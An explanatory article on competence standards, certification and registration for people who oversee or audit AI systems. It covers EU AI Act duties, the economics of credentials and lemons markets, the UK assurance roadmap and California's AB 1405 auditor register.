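# Competence standards and certification for people who oversee or audit AI systems

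## Who must be competent, and what a certificate says

A competence standard for AI oversight sets out what a person must know, be able to do and have done before overseeing or auditing AI systems. An overseer watches a system in use and corrects, overrides or stops it. An auditor examines a system, or the organisation running it, against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. Certification is a third party's statement that someone meets such a standard. It is an old practice in trades such as welding and accountancy, but the demand for it in AI is recent. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that sets rules for AI systems according to their risk, requires organisations to have competent people oversee some systems, and buyers increasingly want an outsider's opinion of AI products.

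### An overseer and an auditor at work

A hospital doctor, for example, might use software to read knee scans. When the software flags an MRI as showing a torn anterior cruciate ligament, one of the ligaments that hold the joint together, the doctor has a few minutes to accept or reject the finding based on the image, the patient's history and often an examination of the knee. If the software is wrong, the doctor's job is to notice before anyone books an operation.

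People typically fail at this through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows that it is wrong. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites a randomised crossover study in which 40 clinicians diagnosed this injury on MRI both with and without an AI tool. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance. This figure does not show whether they did better or worse overall with the tool, but it does show that their medical training had not eliminated the bias.

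Someone hired to audit a recruitment tool assesses the tool as a whole and decides nothing about any applicant. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes how such tools work. The software extracts structured facts from CVs and job descriptions and turns them into numerical vectors. It scores each applicant by how closely their vector matches the job's, or uses a language model's recommendation, and ranks the scores into a shortlist. A recruiter makes the final decision. The auditor may spend weeks examining documents, logs and test results to find out, for example, whether the tool scores one group of applicants lower than another for no good reason, or whether it does what its maker claims.

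The knowledge an auditor needs depends on how the maker built the tool. In an older system that counts weighted keywords, an auditor can trace a low score to the missing words. Scores are much harder to trace in systems that compare dense vectors or use a language model for the whole comparison. If the maker built on another company's model, it may lack the technical information it needs to show that its own product complies with the law, and then it can't give that information to an auditor either.

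The recruitment tool also has an overseer, the recruiter, who knows the vacancy and can reopen a rejected application but cannot tell from one shortlist whether the tool marks down women across ten thousand applications. The auditor can find that pattern but is no help when the software misreads a PDF and drops a good candidate from the list. An examination designed for one of these roles would therefore be a poor test of competence in the other.

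### From accreditation to the certified person

In personal certification, a certification body assesses people and issues certificates, and an accreditation authority checks that the certification body is competent and impartial. A scheme owner sets the rules for which skills count, how to assess them and how long a certificate lasts. The draft revision of ISO/IEC 17024, the International Organization for Standardization's standard for bodies that certify people, defines most of these roles (ISO, 2025). Under the draft, the scheme owner can be the certification body itself, a government authority or some other organisation.

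Suppose a college of radiologists draws up a scheme for doctors who use scan-reading software. A certification body takes applications, checks that applicants meet the entry requirements, examines them and decides who passes. ISO's draft forbids the body to delegate that decision. Doctors who pass stay certified only while they continue to meet the requirements. The accreditation authority inspects how the certification body works but does not assess the doctors, so its approval is direct evidence about the body and only indirect evidence about the doctors who passed.

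Accreditors can use the ISO standard to assess certification bodies, but a body can issue certificates without seeking accreditation, and its certificates will look much the same as an accredited body's.

ISO defines competence as the ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results, and qualification as demonstrated education, training and work experience. A CV can establish a qualification, but certification is supposed to establish competence, and only within a scope, meaning the specific functions that the holder can perform. A certificate for auditing recruitment tools is no evidence that its holder can audit AI that reads scans.

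People use the word "certificate" loosely, and it helps to set certification beside the credentials that resemble it.

| Credential | Who grants it | What the holder has shown | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course certificate | The trainer | Attendance, sometimes with a test at the end | None by itself |
| Certification | A certification body | A pass in an assessment against a competence standard | None, unless a law or contract refers to it |
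| Registration | Whoever keeps the list | Anything from a name and a fee to a full examination | Depends on the list |
| Licence | A public authority, or a body with legal powers | Whatever the law demands | Doing the work without one is illegal |

The doctor in the example holds a medical licence and may also have a course certificate from the supplier's half-day software demonstration. Neither certifies the doctor as an overseer. The licence permits the doctor to practise medicine, and the authority that granted it may never have checked how the doctor responds when a program displays a wrong answer with high confidence.

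Much of the AI certification now on sale covers organisations or products rather than individuals. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, an October 2026 news report, describes three new services from the British Standards Institution: one assesses high-risk biometric systems, one tests applications built on language models, and one examines how a company manages the risks of a particular product. BSI already certified organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI across a whole organisation. None of the four certifies an individual's competence. A hospital could hold the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and still give a doctor an AI scan reader without explaining it.

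Accreditation should be read with the same care. The Dutch Accreditation Council has accredited DEKRA, a testing company, to assess biometric AI systems, which are products rather than people. This does not make DEKRA a notified body, the status an organisation needs to carry out the outside assessments that the AI Act makes compulsory. Neither DEKRA nor BSI had announced that status when Biometric Update reported. The outlet suggests asking of any such service what it assesses, against which requirements, who does the assessing and what the resulting certificate will be recognised for. The same questions apply to certificates for people.

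### What EU law requires of overseers

The AI Act distinguishes providers, which develop a system and put it on the market, from deployers, such as the hospital and the employer, which use it under their own authority. Article 26, as published on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires the deployer of a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A system can legally count as high-risk in two main ways. Recruitment tools qualify under Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. Scan-reading software can qualify under Annex I, a list of product-safety laws that includes the EU's rules on medical devices.

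In draft guidelines of May 2026, the Commission took the position that human involvement does not affect whether a system counts as high-risk, as Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) explains. An employer using a high-risk system must therefore still find a competent overseer, even if a recruiter makes the final decision.

Article 14 places the corresponding duty on the provider, which must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what the design must enable overseers to do, from understanding the system's limits to stopping it. The article also contains the Act's only rule about how many people are needed. Where a system identifies people remotely by their biometric data, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority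 have separately confirmed it. National or EU law can lift that rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Article 4 covers AI literacy. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, which reproduces the current legal text, defines this as the skills, knowledge and understanding that let people deploy AI in an informed way and be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. This is general awareness, and the duty covers every AI system, high-risk or not. It is also the provision that has changed most. The original Article 4 obliged providers and deployers to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since 27 July 2026, replaced this with a duty to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, and added that organisations need not guarantee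 any specific level in any individual. Its recitals, the numbered reasons at the front of an EU law, attribute the change to the burden on smaller companies and to doubts that a strict duty suited every kind of organisation.

The Omnibus left Article 26 unchanged, including its sentence on competence, training, authority and support, according to the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 reprinted in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. So although an employer's duty towards staff in general is now softer, its duty towards the people it assigns to oversee high-risk systems is the same as before. Under the EU regulation, the high-risk rules, including Articles 14 and 26, now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems, such as the recruitment tool, and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems, such as the scan reader. Annex III systems had been due to comply on 2 August 2026.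 The stated reason for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

There are exceptions, and they are easy to miss:

- A system already on the market before its date stays outside the rules until its design changes significantly. Where public authorities are the intended users, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.
- For Annex I systems the Commission can limit the provider's duties, Article 14 included, where product law already gives equal protection. That power does not reach Article 26, so the hospital would still have to find a competent doctor.
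- The Omnibus moved machinery into a part of Annex I to which most of the Act does not apply. The Commission must write the Act's design requirements into the machinery rules, but Article 26 is not on the list of provisions to carry over. For AI that is high-risk only because it is a safety component of a machine, the duty to assign competent overseers seems to have dropped out.

The Act names no certificate for overseers. Its provisions on certificates concern AI systems, as does its public database. Article 26 leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources, so in practice the deployer decides what competence is necessary and who has it. The Commission took a similar position on Article 4 before the Omnibus. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy*, organisations did not need training certificates and could rely on internal records. However,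 the Commission warned in its *AI Literacy Questions and Answers* that asking staff to read the instructions for use might not be enough. A company is wrong to market its course as the certificate the AI Act requires, but a good certificate may still be useful evidence for a deployer that has to defend its choice of overseer. The Commission may give more detail, since the Omnibus added Article 26 to the provisions on which it must issue guidelines.

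The Act creates much less demand for auditors. Among the Annex III uses, it currently requires outside assessment only for biometric systems, so the recruitment tool's maker can assess its own compliance. If the maker hires an auditor, it is probably to satisfy a customer, an investor, an insurer or some other law. The Omnibus allows the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, to appoint independent external experts and auditors to help monitor the systems it supervises, but it names no credential for them either.

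### Competence, authority, time and independence

An examination can show that a doctor spots bad readings, but it cannot authorize the doctor to act on them, which is why Article 26 lists authority separately. If a hospital requires doctors to justify it in writing to a department head each time they reject the software's finding, but requires nothing when they accept it, most will learn not to override the software even though they all have the formal power to do so.

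Support under Article 26 includes time and information. A doctor who catches nine in ten errors with five minutes per scan may catch far fewer with one minute, but the certificate will be the same. Punzi and colleagues point out that gaps in what model suppliers disclose are passed down the supply chain and leave the deployer struggling to oversee the system meaningfully, however able its staff.

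Bauer goes further, arguing that outsiders cannot observe oversight capability. A client or regulator can see that an organisation assigned and trained someone, but these facts are poor evidence of whether that person would catch an error. Bauer, who runs a compliance advisory firm, concludes that a provider can vouch for the capability only by promising to pay when it fails. The argument is too strong for competence, because an examiner can plant known errors and count how many a candidate finds. It is much more persuasive for the overseer's authority and time, which exist only in the workplace and which the deployer can change the day after the examination.

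Independence, meaning freedom from interests that would bias a conclusion, is a separate matter, and it is much more important for auditors than for overseers. Article 26 does not require it of overseers, who usually work for the deployer. A hospital, for example, would want the doctors who check its scans to have a stake in the hospital. But the maker of the recruitment tool usually chooses and pays the auditor, and a competent auditor who hopes for next year's contract may find a fault and understate it. An independent auditor who doesn't understand how the tool scores people may miss the fault altogether.

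In ISO's draft, "impartiality" refers to how the certification body treats the people it assesses. The body must manage its own conflicts of interest and not let commercial pressure sway its decisions. It can fully meet that requirement and still certify an auditor whose only client is the company under audit.

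## Identifying the information gap a certificate should close

A certificate for auditors is useful only if it gives someone information they lack. Economists call this kind of gap an information asymmetry, in which one party to a transaction or rule knows something relevant that another cannot check. An audit of a recruitment tool involves three such asymmetries. The company that hires the auditor cannot tell whether the auditor is competent. The auditor cannot see everything the tool's maker knows about it. The applicants ranked by the tool, and the regulator acting for them, see at most a published conclusion and can judge neither the auditor nor the tool.

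A certificate of competence helps most when a buyer knows little about the auditor. It does little for an auditor who knows too little about the tool, because passing an examination doesn't give the auditor access to anyone's files. It partly helps the public, since a reader who knows that the auditor was competent still doesn't know what the auditor looked at or who chose the scope.

### Why good auditors may leave

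*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gives the standard account of the buyer's problem, using the example of used cars. Owners know whether their car is good or a "lemon" (a bad one), but buyers cannot tell, so all the cars sell at the same price. Owners of good cars cannot get what their cars are worth, so they keep them. The average car on sale is then worse, buyers offer less, and the owners of the next-best cars keep theirs too.

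Akerlof showed that this can continue until nothing sells. In his model, car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers value it at one and a half times that, so every sale could benefit both sides. But at a price of 1, only owners whose cars are worth 1 or less to them will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5, which buyers value at 0.75, so buyers refuse to pay 1. The same thing happens at every other price, because buyers value the average car on offer at three quarters of its price at most.

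Poor audits can likewise drive good ones out of the market when buyers cannot tell them apart. Suppose, with invented figures, that a good audit is worth 100 to the buyer and costs the auditor 70, while a poor one is worth 20 and costs 10. Half of the auditors do good audits and half do poor ones, each auditor does one audit, and buyers bid the price up to what they think an audit is worth. Buyers will then pay at most 60, the average of 100 and 20. Good auditors would lose 10 on each audit at that price, so they leave. Once buyers realise that only poor auditors remain, the price falls to 20. Poor auditors still earn 10 each, but the market loses every good audit, each of which would have produced a gain of 30.

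The collapse depends on the share of auditors who are good. If it were above 62.5 per cent, the average audit would be worth more than 70 and the good auditors could stay, but they would have little reason to improve. Akerlof pointed out that when buyers judge by the average, the returns to quality go mainly to the whole group. An auditor who spends a year learning to test language models raises the trade's reputation very slightly and earns no more than anyone else.

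It is less clear how often real markets unravel like this. Creane and Jeitschko (2009) started from the premise that many studies had failed to find the effect, and Akerlof listed several things that counteract it, including guarantees and brand names. A buyer may trust an audit firm because of its record in other fields and never ask what certificates its staff hold.

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) gives some evidence that buyers of AI audits lack information about their quality. It put the country's market for AI assurance, the business of checking AI systems and vouching for them, at just over £1 billion in 2024 and called the quality of what that market sells "currently unclear". Certificates in AI assurance already existed, but the government found it hard to establish how good they were, and none came from a body accredited by UKAS, the national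 accreditation service. These findings don't show that good auditors have left the market. The market was growing, but it could have grown even if only poor auditors remained.

### When a certificate sorts good auditors from poor ones

Spence (1973) argued in *Job Market Signaling* that a credential can inform an employer who cannot observe ability before hiring only if it costs able people less to obtain than it costs others, counting time and effort as well as money. In Spence's example, one group of workers is worth 1 to the employer and the other is worth 2. Education costs the first group 1 per unit and the second group half that, and it makes no one more productive. If employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else, education is worthwhile for the more able workers, who spend 0.75 to gain 1, but not for the less able, who would have to spend 1.5. Employers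 then find that the educated workers are the more able ones, as they believed, and keep paying on that basis.

Now suppose the audit market has a certificate with a fee of 10. Buyers at first believe its holders are good, so they pay 100 for a certified audit and 20 for any other. A good auditor who needs no extra preparation earns 20 after spending 70 on the work and 10 on the fee, and so returns to the market. A poor auditor, who spends 10 on the work, earns 10 without the certificate and would earn 90 with it, before subtracting the burden of passing. Poor auditors therefore stay away only if that burden is equivalent to at least 80, made up of the fee and another 70 in study, failed attempts or anything else they would rather avoid.

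A higher fee would make things worse. Good auditors can afford to spend at most 30 on the certificate, while poor ones profit at any total below 80, so a fee of 50 would deter only the good auditors. The examination has to separate the two groups. If each sitting costs 10 and candidates can resit as often as they like, a poor auditor with less than a one-in-eight chance of passing each time has no reason to try, because even a one-in-eight chance of gaining 80 is worth only the 10 it costs to sit.

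Suppose, however, that a cramming course costing 15 lets a poor auditor pass at the first attempt. Passing now costs 25 in all, and the poor auditor earns 65 instead of 10, so every poor auditor signs up. Half the certificate holders are then poor, and buyers who discover this will pay only 60. Good auditors need 80 to cover the work and the fee, so they leave again. No price solves the problem, because anything above 45 for a certified audit attracts poor auditors.

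| Situation | Price of a certified audit | Good auditor earns | Poor auditor earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No certificate | None on sale; all audits fetch 20 | Nothing, having left | 10 |
| Passing costs a poor auditor 80 or more | 100 | 20 | 10, uncertified |
| Cramming works and buyers haven't noticed | 100 | 20 | 65 |
| Cramming works and buyers know it | 20 | Nothing, having left | 10, uncertified |

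How long the situation in the third row lasts depends on how quickly buyers learn. In Spence's model, the employer finds out what a worker can do after hiring them, and in Akerlof's, the owner finds out how good the car is by driving it. The buyer of an audit that found nothing may never learn that it missed something, so a worthless certificate could keep its reputation for years. Most certificates also cover more than one audit. If a certificate covers ten, a poor auditor stands to gain 800 from it instead of 80, and an examination that deterred the cheat when the certificate covered one audit no longer does.

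Spence found other outcomes that should worry a scheme's designers. Everyone may meet a requirement because employers penalise those who don't, even though meeting it gives employers no information about them. A credential can also be informative about one kind of work and useless for another. A written exam on the AI Act would be easier for good lawyers than for bad ones, so it is a sensible signal of legal knowledge, but it may be no harder for bad software testers than for good ones.

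A certificate can be wasteful even if it perfectly separates good auditors from poor ones. Suppose 70 per cent of auditors are good. Without a certificate, the average audit is worth 76, so the good auditors stay and earn 6 each. With one, they earn 20 each, so they will campaign for it. But the same audits take place either way, and the only change in the total gain is the loss of the fee of 10 that each good auditor pays. The good auditors earn more only because poor auditors are paid less. Good auditors' support for certification is therefore weak evidence that the market needs it. The case for a certificate is stronger where good auditors are leaving or refusing the work.

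### Setting a minimum

A certificate still lets incompetent auditors sell their services to willing buyers. In *Quacks, Lemons and Licensing* (1979), Leland examined the alternative, a minimum standard that keeps such auditors out of the market. He concluded that quality can deteriorate in any market where buyers know less than sellers, and that a minimum standard raises welfare in some cases but is not generally the ideal remedy.

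The blog Healthcare Economist explains how a minimum standard can raise quality. Better sellers have better-paid alternatives, so at any given price only those below some level of quality stay in the market. A standard excludes the worst of them, which raises average quality. Buyers then pay more and some better sellers return, but the excluded sellers lose out. The benefit is greatest where buyers care a lot about quality, keep buying when prices go up, and can get higher quality without much extra cost. According to the blog, Leland accepted that certification would probably be the better choice where it is affordable.

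In the invented market, a voluntary certificate is better than a compulsory test. A compulsory test with the same fee would also leave good auditors earning 20, but it would end the poor audits, each of which was still worth 10 more than it cost. The compulsory test could be better if poor audits hurt people outside the deal, such as applicants rejected by a biased tool that a careless auditor had cleared.

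Leland also found that a profession that sets its own standard will probably set it too high. This is one route to capture, in which a rule is steered towards the interests of the people it governs.

Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, agreed that lemons markets are a general phenomenon but denied that they justify licensing by themselves. Leland's model assumes that suppliers' opportunity costs, meaning what they give up to do this work, rise as quality rises. Metzger assumed that they fall, in which case it no longer follows that licensing always helps. Leland's assumption seems more plausible for AI auditors, since people who can test a language model properly can usually find well-paid work building one. Smaller assurance firms told the UK government that they struggle to attract and keep people with the right skills.

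Stanford GSB (2018) reports a more radical objection from the finance scholar Jonathan Berk, who found that consumers lose even when an agency merely informs them about practitioners' quality. Berk argues that prices are already lower to reflect the risk of meeting a charlatan, and that forcing the charlatans out reduces competition and raises prices. The audit example partly supports this. Buyers pay 20 for an audit worth 20 before the certificate and 100 for one worth 100 afterwards, so the auditors take the whole gain. If good auditors had to compete harder for clients, buyers would keep some of it.

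### The same reasoning applied to AI

Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021) applied this thinking to AI in *AI Certification*, drawing mainly on research into how companies use certificates. They distinguish the problem of choosing a good supplier from the problem of monitoring whether the supplier does what it agreed to do. They also divide what outsiders cannot see into two kinds. Credence attributes, such as bias in a recruitment tool, emerge only over many observations. Outsiders cannot detect Potemkin attributes, such as how thoroughly the maker tested the tool before selling it, without inside information. An auditor's skill is closer to a credence attribute, because one report reveals little about it but a long enough practical test can measure it.

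On their account, a certificate can fail in two ways. Its holders may not meet the criteria, as with the crammers, or they may meet criteria that don't achieve the certificate's purpose, as when every certified auditor can recite the law but still overlooks the biased scores. To prevent the first failure, they recommend repeated assessment by qualified, independent assessors who gather their own evidence. Assessment should not be so burdensome that competent people stay away, which in the invented market means keeping the good auditor's total cost below 30.

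Cihon and colleagues compared four types of AI certification and rated schemes for individuals lowest, with a low score against both kinds of failure. Schemes for organisations scored high against the first kind and medium against the second. They gave two main reasons for the low scores of individual schemes. Knowledge of methods for fairness, safety and explanation goes out of date quickly, and existing schemes did nothing to keep holders current. Examiners also cannot readily test moral character.

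The ratings are their own judgement, based on only two schemes for individuals. One was a two-day executive course at Queen's University in Canada that had not yet run. The other was Elements of AI, Finland's public course, which gives a certificate to anyone who completes 90 per cent of the exercises and scores at least half marks on those attempted. Both award only course certificates. The low scores are a reasonable warning about courses but weak evidence about a demanding practical examination, although the knowledge it tests would go out of date just as fast.

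### When the buyer wants a clean report

So far the buyer has wanted a good audit but could not recognise one. The maker of the recruitment tool may not want a good audit. Suppose a clean report would bring the maker 100 in extra sales and a report of bias would bring nothing. A poor auditor, who would miss the bias, will supply a clean report for a little over 10. A good auditor would charge 70 or more and find the problem. A maker that suspects its tool is biased would mainly use a certificate that identifies good auditors to avoid them. Even a maker with a sound tool has no reason to pay 70 for a clean report it can get for much less.

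This changes when outsiders care who signed the report, because the auditee then wants a competent auditor too. If customers, insurers or a regulator accept reports only from certified auditors, the maker of a sound tool will pay 80 for a report worth 100, and the maker of the biased tool must fix it or go without a report.

Cihon and colleagues make the same point in general terms, that voluntary schemes can succeed where there is demand. Malta launched a voluntary state scheme for certifying AI systems in the summer of 2020 and expected government purchasers, businesses and consumers to create the demand. Nobody had applied by the time Cihon and colleagues published in spring 2021. The first months of a scheme in one small country prove little, but a scheme's founders should be able to name a purchaser, insurer or regulator that will reject uncertified work. The UK government argues that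 demand for a recognised profession is growing and cites a call for registration from BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT. But BCS is a professional body, and its support doesn't show that any buyer would pay more for a registered auditor.

Outside demand for competence doesn't make auditors honest. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), a Fortune opinion piece by the head of a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, describes an evaluator who agrees to a narrow scope, tests what falls within it and issues a favourable report, which customers may mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. A highly skilled evaluator with a valid certificate could do this. Whether auditors report differently when someone else pays them is a separate question that researchers can test by experiment.

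The lemons model fits better when the deployer commissions the audit. A hospital deciding whether to buy scan-reading software gains nothing from a flattering report, so it has its own reasons to look for a certified auditor. But that auditor has to get information from a supplier that didn't hire them and may not want the audit.

### What the auditor cannot get to see

The UK government's list of information an auditor may need includes the system's specified limits, its training data and outputs, its algorithm and parameters, the arrangements for monitoring and updating it, and the documents on how the company manages it. Some audits need only paperwork, while others need full access to the system's inner workings.

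Assurance firms told the government that they often cannot get the information they need. The companies they assess worry about confidential material such as training data, put commercial delivery first, or don't realise what risks their systems pose. Some fear creating a security problem by handing over too much, because nobody has told them exactly what an auditor needs. Others never kept the records in a usable form. The government gives no figures for how often this happens, and much of its evidence comes from the firms that want the access. But the explanation is plausible, and it fits the disclosure gaps that Punzi and colleagues described further up the supply chain.

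A certificate does little about any of this. A certified auditor who is refused the training data is in the same position as an uncertified one. Neither a competence standard nor a professional code gives auditors a right to information, but a standard can require them to know what to ask for and to state in the report what they did not receive. A code with duties of confidentiality might also make companies more willing to share, and the government wants a consortium of professional and standards bodies to draft a voluntary code of ethics.

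Measures that directly improve auditors' access to information fall outside certification. The government's options include transparency standards, guidelines setting out in advance what both sides can expect, and secure computing environments in which an evaluator can work on a system without exposing confidential material. The UK's AI Security Institute, the AI developer Anthropic and the privacy-technology organisation OpenMined have piloted the use of such an environment. The consortium will also map what information different types of audit need. Auditors can secure some access sooner through their contracts if they insist on a list of records before agreeing a price.

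### What the public and the regulator can judge

People who rely on an audit without commissioning it have the least information for judging it. On 29 September 2026 the White House released an accord under which AI developers are to bring in outside auditors or evaluators to check whether their safeguards work. Desai objects that the accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could both comply with assessments of very different rigour. Desai's firm would profit from stricter rules, but any reader can confirm the omissions in the text.

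A certificate could establish who is qualified, provided outsiders can look up the holder and see what the certificate covers. To answer the remaining questions, Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships, submit to independent quality review and say in the report what they left out. A regulator may be better placed than the public to answer those questions if it has legal powers to demand the auditor's working papers or repeat some of the tests.

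The information gap is different for overseers because the deployer usually employs them. A hospital can watch a doctor use the scan reader and slip in a few scans with known errors, so it needs a certificate less than the buyer of an audit does, except when hiring. Patients and others outside the hospital can't make these checks, so they have the most to learn from an overseer's certificate, but they would rarely be the ones paying for it.

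## Choosing between a voluntary certificate, a register and a licence

A government that wants to help patients and job applicants judge overseers and auditors can leave certification to the market, keep a public register, or forbid unlicensed people to do the work. These options all apply to the people who provide the service. Governments also have to decide whether to require anyone to commission an audit or appoint a qualified overseer. New York City's law on hiring tools requires employers to obtain a bias audit but doesn't require the auditor to hold a credential. California took roughly the opposite approach in 2026, regulating auditors rather than their clients.

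### What each form forbids, tests and costs

A voluntary certificate scheme prohibits only false claims to hold the certificate. Anyone who fails the exam or never takes it can still sell audits, and only people who expect to earn back the certificate's cost will pay for it. Losing the certificate is therefore a milder penalty than it sounds. In the invented market, an auditor who lost a trusted certificate would see the price of an audit fall from 100 to 20 but could still find clients.

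A register lists practitioners by name, so the public can complain about them and an official can remove them. If the law also bars unlisted people from the work, anyone removed has to stop doing it, and the register is much like a licence, except that it may have no entry test.

A compulsory register without a test can make the lemons problem worse. Suppose the invented market had one, with the same fee of 10 per auditor. Both good and poor auditors would be on it, so buyers would learn nothing about quality, but a good audit would cost 80 to supply instead of 70. Good auditors could stay only if at least 75 per cent of auditors were good, up from 62.5 per cent without the register. A real annual fee would be spread over many audits, so it would do much less harm. Still, a register can bring good auditors back only if the threat of removal drives the poor ones out, which depends on somebody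 noticing poor audits.

A state can also designate some practitioners as meeting its standard and leave everyone else free to work. This is in effect a voluntary certificate issued by the government. California now has both a register and a designation scheme, so it appears in two of the rows below.

| Form | What it forbids | What it tests at entry | What it costs entrants | What withdrawal does |
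|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary certificate | Claiming it falsely | Competence, if the examination is good | Fee and preparation, for those who apply | Holder loses the credential and can still work |
| Register with a ban (AB 1405, from 2029) | Certain audits by unregistered auditors | Nothing; applicants supply information | Annual fee, paperwork and continuing duties | Ends those audits; other work can continue |
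| State designation (SB 813) | Nothing | An organisation's expertise and independence | Gathering evidence of staff, methods and independence | Organisation loses its special status |
| Licence | All work within its scope without permission | Whatever standard the law sets | Meeting the standard, or leaving the trade | Ends all work within its scope |

### What the UK decided to certify

Whoever designs the scheme also has to decide whether to approve the individuals who check AI systems, the processes they use, or the firms that employ them. The UK government compared these three options in its 2025 roadmap.

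Certifying processes would mean issuing a quality mark for a particular method, such as a bias audit or a performance test. Customers would know more clearly what they were buying, and British firms might find it easier to sell abroad because such marks rest on international technical standards. But the government expected certification to be slow and expensive for small firms. It based this on a 2021 survey of firms' experience with the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the cybersecurity of products. Approval took six months to a year on average, and many firms opted out because of the cost. AI assurance firms also combine methods differently for each client. A mark would be hard to update as methods improve, and might suggest that experts agree on best practice when they don't.

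Accrediting firms would give them a recognised badge from UKAS. The government saw two obstacles: firms' services vary so much that it would be hard to write one set of requirements for all of them, and few suitable standards exist. It thought the most feasible option in the near term was to certify a firm's management system, which verifies that the firm delivers a consistent service. This is useful, but a certified firm could still consistently overlook the same kind of bias.

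The UK government concluded that certifying or registering people had the greatest potential in the near term. Firms could show customers that their staff have the right skills, and newcomers could see a path into the work. The scheme could follow the UK Cyber Security Council, which has a common standard of professional competence for cybersecurity workers and also recognises specialisms within the field. It could start with auditors, because auditing is more mature than the rest of AI assurance.

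The government's reasons for preferring to certify people rather than processes have some merit, but they don't separate the two as sharply as its ranking suggests. If experts disagree about how to audit a language model, examiners will also disagree about what a candidate should have found. The better argument, which the government did not spell out, is that a certified person can learn new methods, whereas a certified process must be recertified when its method changes. Certifying people also has a weakness, because good auditors who change employers keep their certificates but leave behind the testing tools and the time they were allowed for the job.

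The government thought it might be premature to set up a regulated body and a professional standard straight away, because the training to support them was still missing. Its planned consortium would first do groundwork, such as developing a skills framework, and certification or registration would come later. The government set no date for that step in its roadmap, and it did not propose a licence.

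Comparing the UK with California requires care with terms. In the UK roadmap, professional certification means a chance to develop expertise, which the government could require accredited trainers to deliver, so it is closer to a course certificate than to certification in the ISO sense. Professional registration means that an authority assesses someone's existing skills, knowledge and experience against professional standards, so a British register of AI auditors would test competence before admission.

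### AB 1405, a register with a ban

California's Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1405 on 9 September 2026. From 1 January 2029, nobody may "offer, sell, or conduct a covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). An audit is covered if it assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that an AI system or model needs in order to comply with state law.

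That definition covers only some AI auditing. If a California statute requires certain safeguards in a recruitment tool, an outsider who checks those safeguards needs to be on the register, but one who measures the tool's accuracy for a customer probably does not. The Act defines an auditor as someone who assesses AI on behalf of a third party, so a company's own staff can apparently check its systems without registering.

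To register, an auditor supplies its business name and contact details, a list of the California laws it audits against, any relevant certifications or accreditations, and a description of its services in no more than 500 words. It also submits a standard operating procedure that names the standards it applies and explains the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods, with trade secrets blacked out if necessary. The Act requires no examination or minimum experience, and it lists no ground for refusing an applicant who supplies everything. The agency will publish what applicants submit, so a weekend course and a demanding certificate could appear side by side on the public list. The agency must also state prominently that registration is not an endorsement.

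Once registered, an auditor must ensure that the people it assigns "collectively possess the knowledge, skills, and abilities necessary to competently perform the audit", including any specialist expertise the subject needs. The duty falls on the firm and applies to the team as a whole, so a lawyer and a machine-learning engineer can satisfy it together even if neither could do the audit alone. This suits a complicated system better than requiring each person to have all the expertise. But the Act doesn't specify what knowledge a bias audit requires, and nobody checks the team before it starts work.

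The Act requires registered auditors to comply with any further professional standards that the agency adopts, which may cover competence. The agency could therefore write a detailed competence standard without new legislation, and might also recognise a personal certificate as one way to meet it. Until it does, the register's only competence requirement is a single general sentence.

Its rules on independence are far more exact:

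- An auditor may not take on a covered audit if it has an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. A reasonable fee does not count as such an interest.
- It may not evaluate its own work, such as a control that it designed for the auditee.
- People working on the audit may not seek or accept a job with the auditee while it lasts.
- Nobody may work on the audit who, in the previous 12 months, was employed by the auditee with material responsibility for its subject matter.

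Licensed accountants can satisfy these rules by following their own profession's.

The disclosure rules are just as specific. The auditor's report must give the scope, the results and their basis, and suggested remedies for any faults. It must also list anything within the scope that the auditor didn't assess and any material gaps in the evidence or access available. An auditor who never saw the training data must therefore say so in the report, which partly solves the information problem that certificates don't address. However, the Act requires the auditor to give the report only to the auditee. Rejected job applicants will be able to look up who the auditor is and what standards it applies, but the Act gives them no right to see its findings.

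This also affects how auditors are removed. The agency can strike an auditor off and refer it to the Attorney General for any violation, after written notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. It can investigate when it receives a report of misconduct, which anyone can submit on its website. But a maker that wanted a clean audit report and got one won't complain, and outsiders have seen too little to do so, so the most likely informants are the auditor's own employees. The Act protects them from retaliation. It also requires auditors to keep their supporting documents for at least ten years, so an investigator may be able to examine them long after the audit.

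### When the register opens

AB 1405 gave the agency until 1 January 2029 to build the register, but the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on 18 September, moved the deadline to 1 December 2027. The agency must then start issuing registration numbers and publishing auditors' details. A law-firm summary on Mondaq gives the correct date in one passage but 1 May 2027 in another. The May date is the deadline for the agency to publish its criteria for the designation scheme under the second law.

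The order does not change the ban on unregistered audits, which starts on 1 January 2029. Registration will be voluntary for the 13 months before then. On a plain reading, a firm that registers early takes on the reporting and independence duties at once, while its unregistered competitors can put them off. Some firms will accept that to advertise a registration number. Others have good reason to wait until the last few weeks of 2028, so the number of names on the register during that year may be a poor guide to how many auditors intend to stay in the business.

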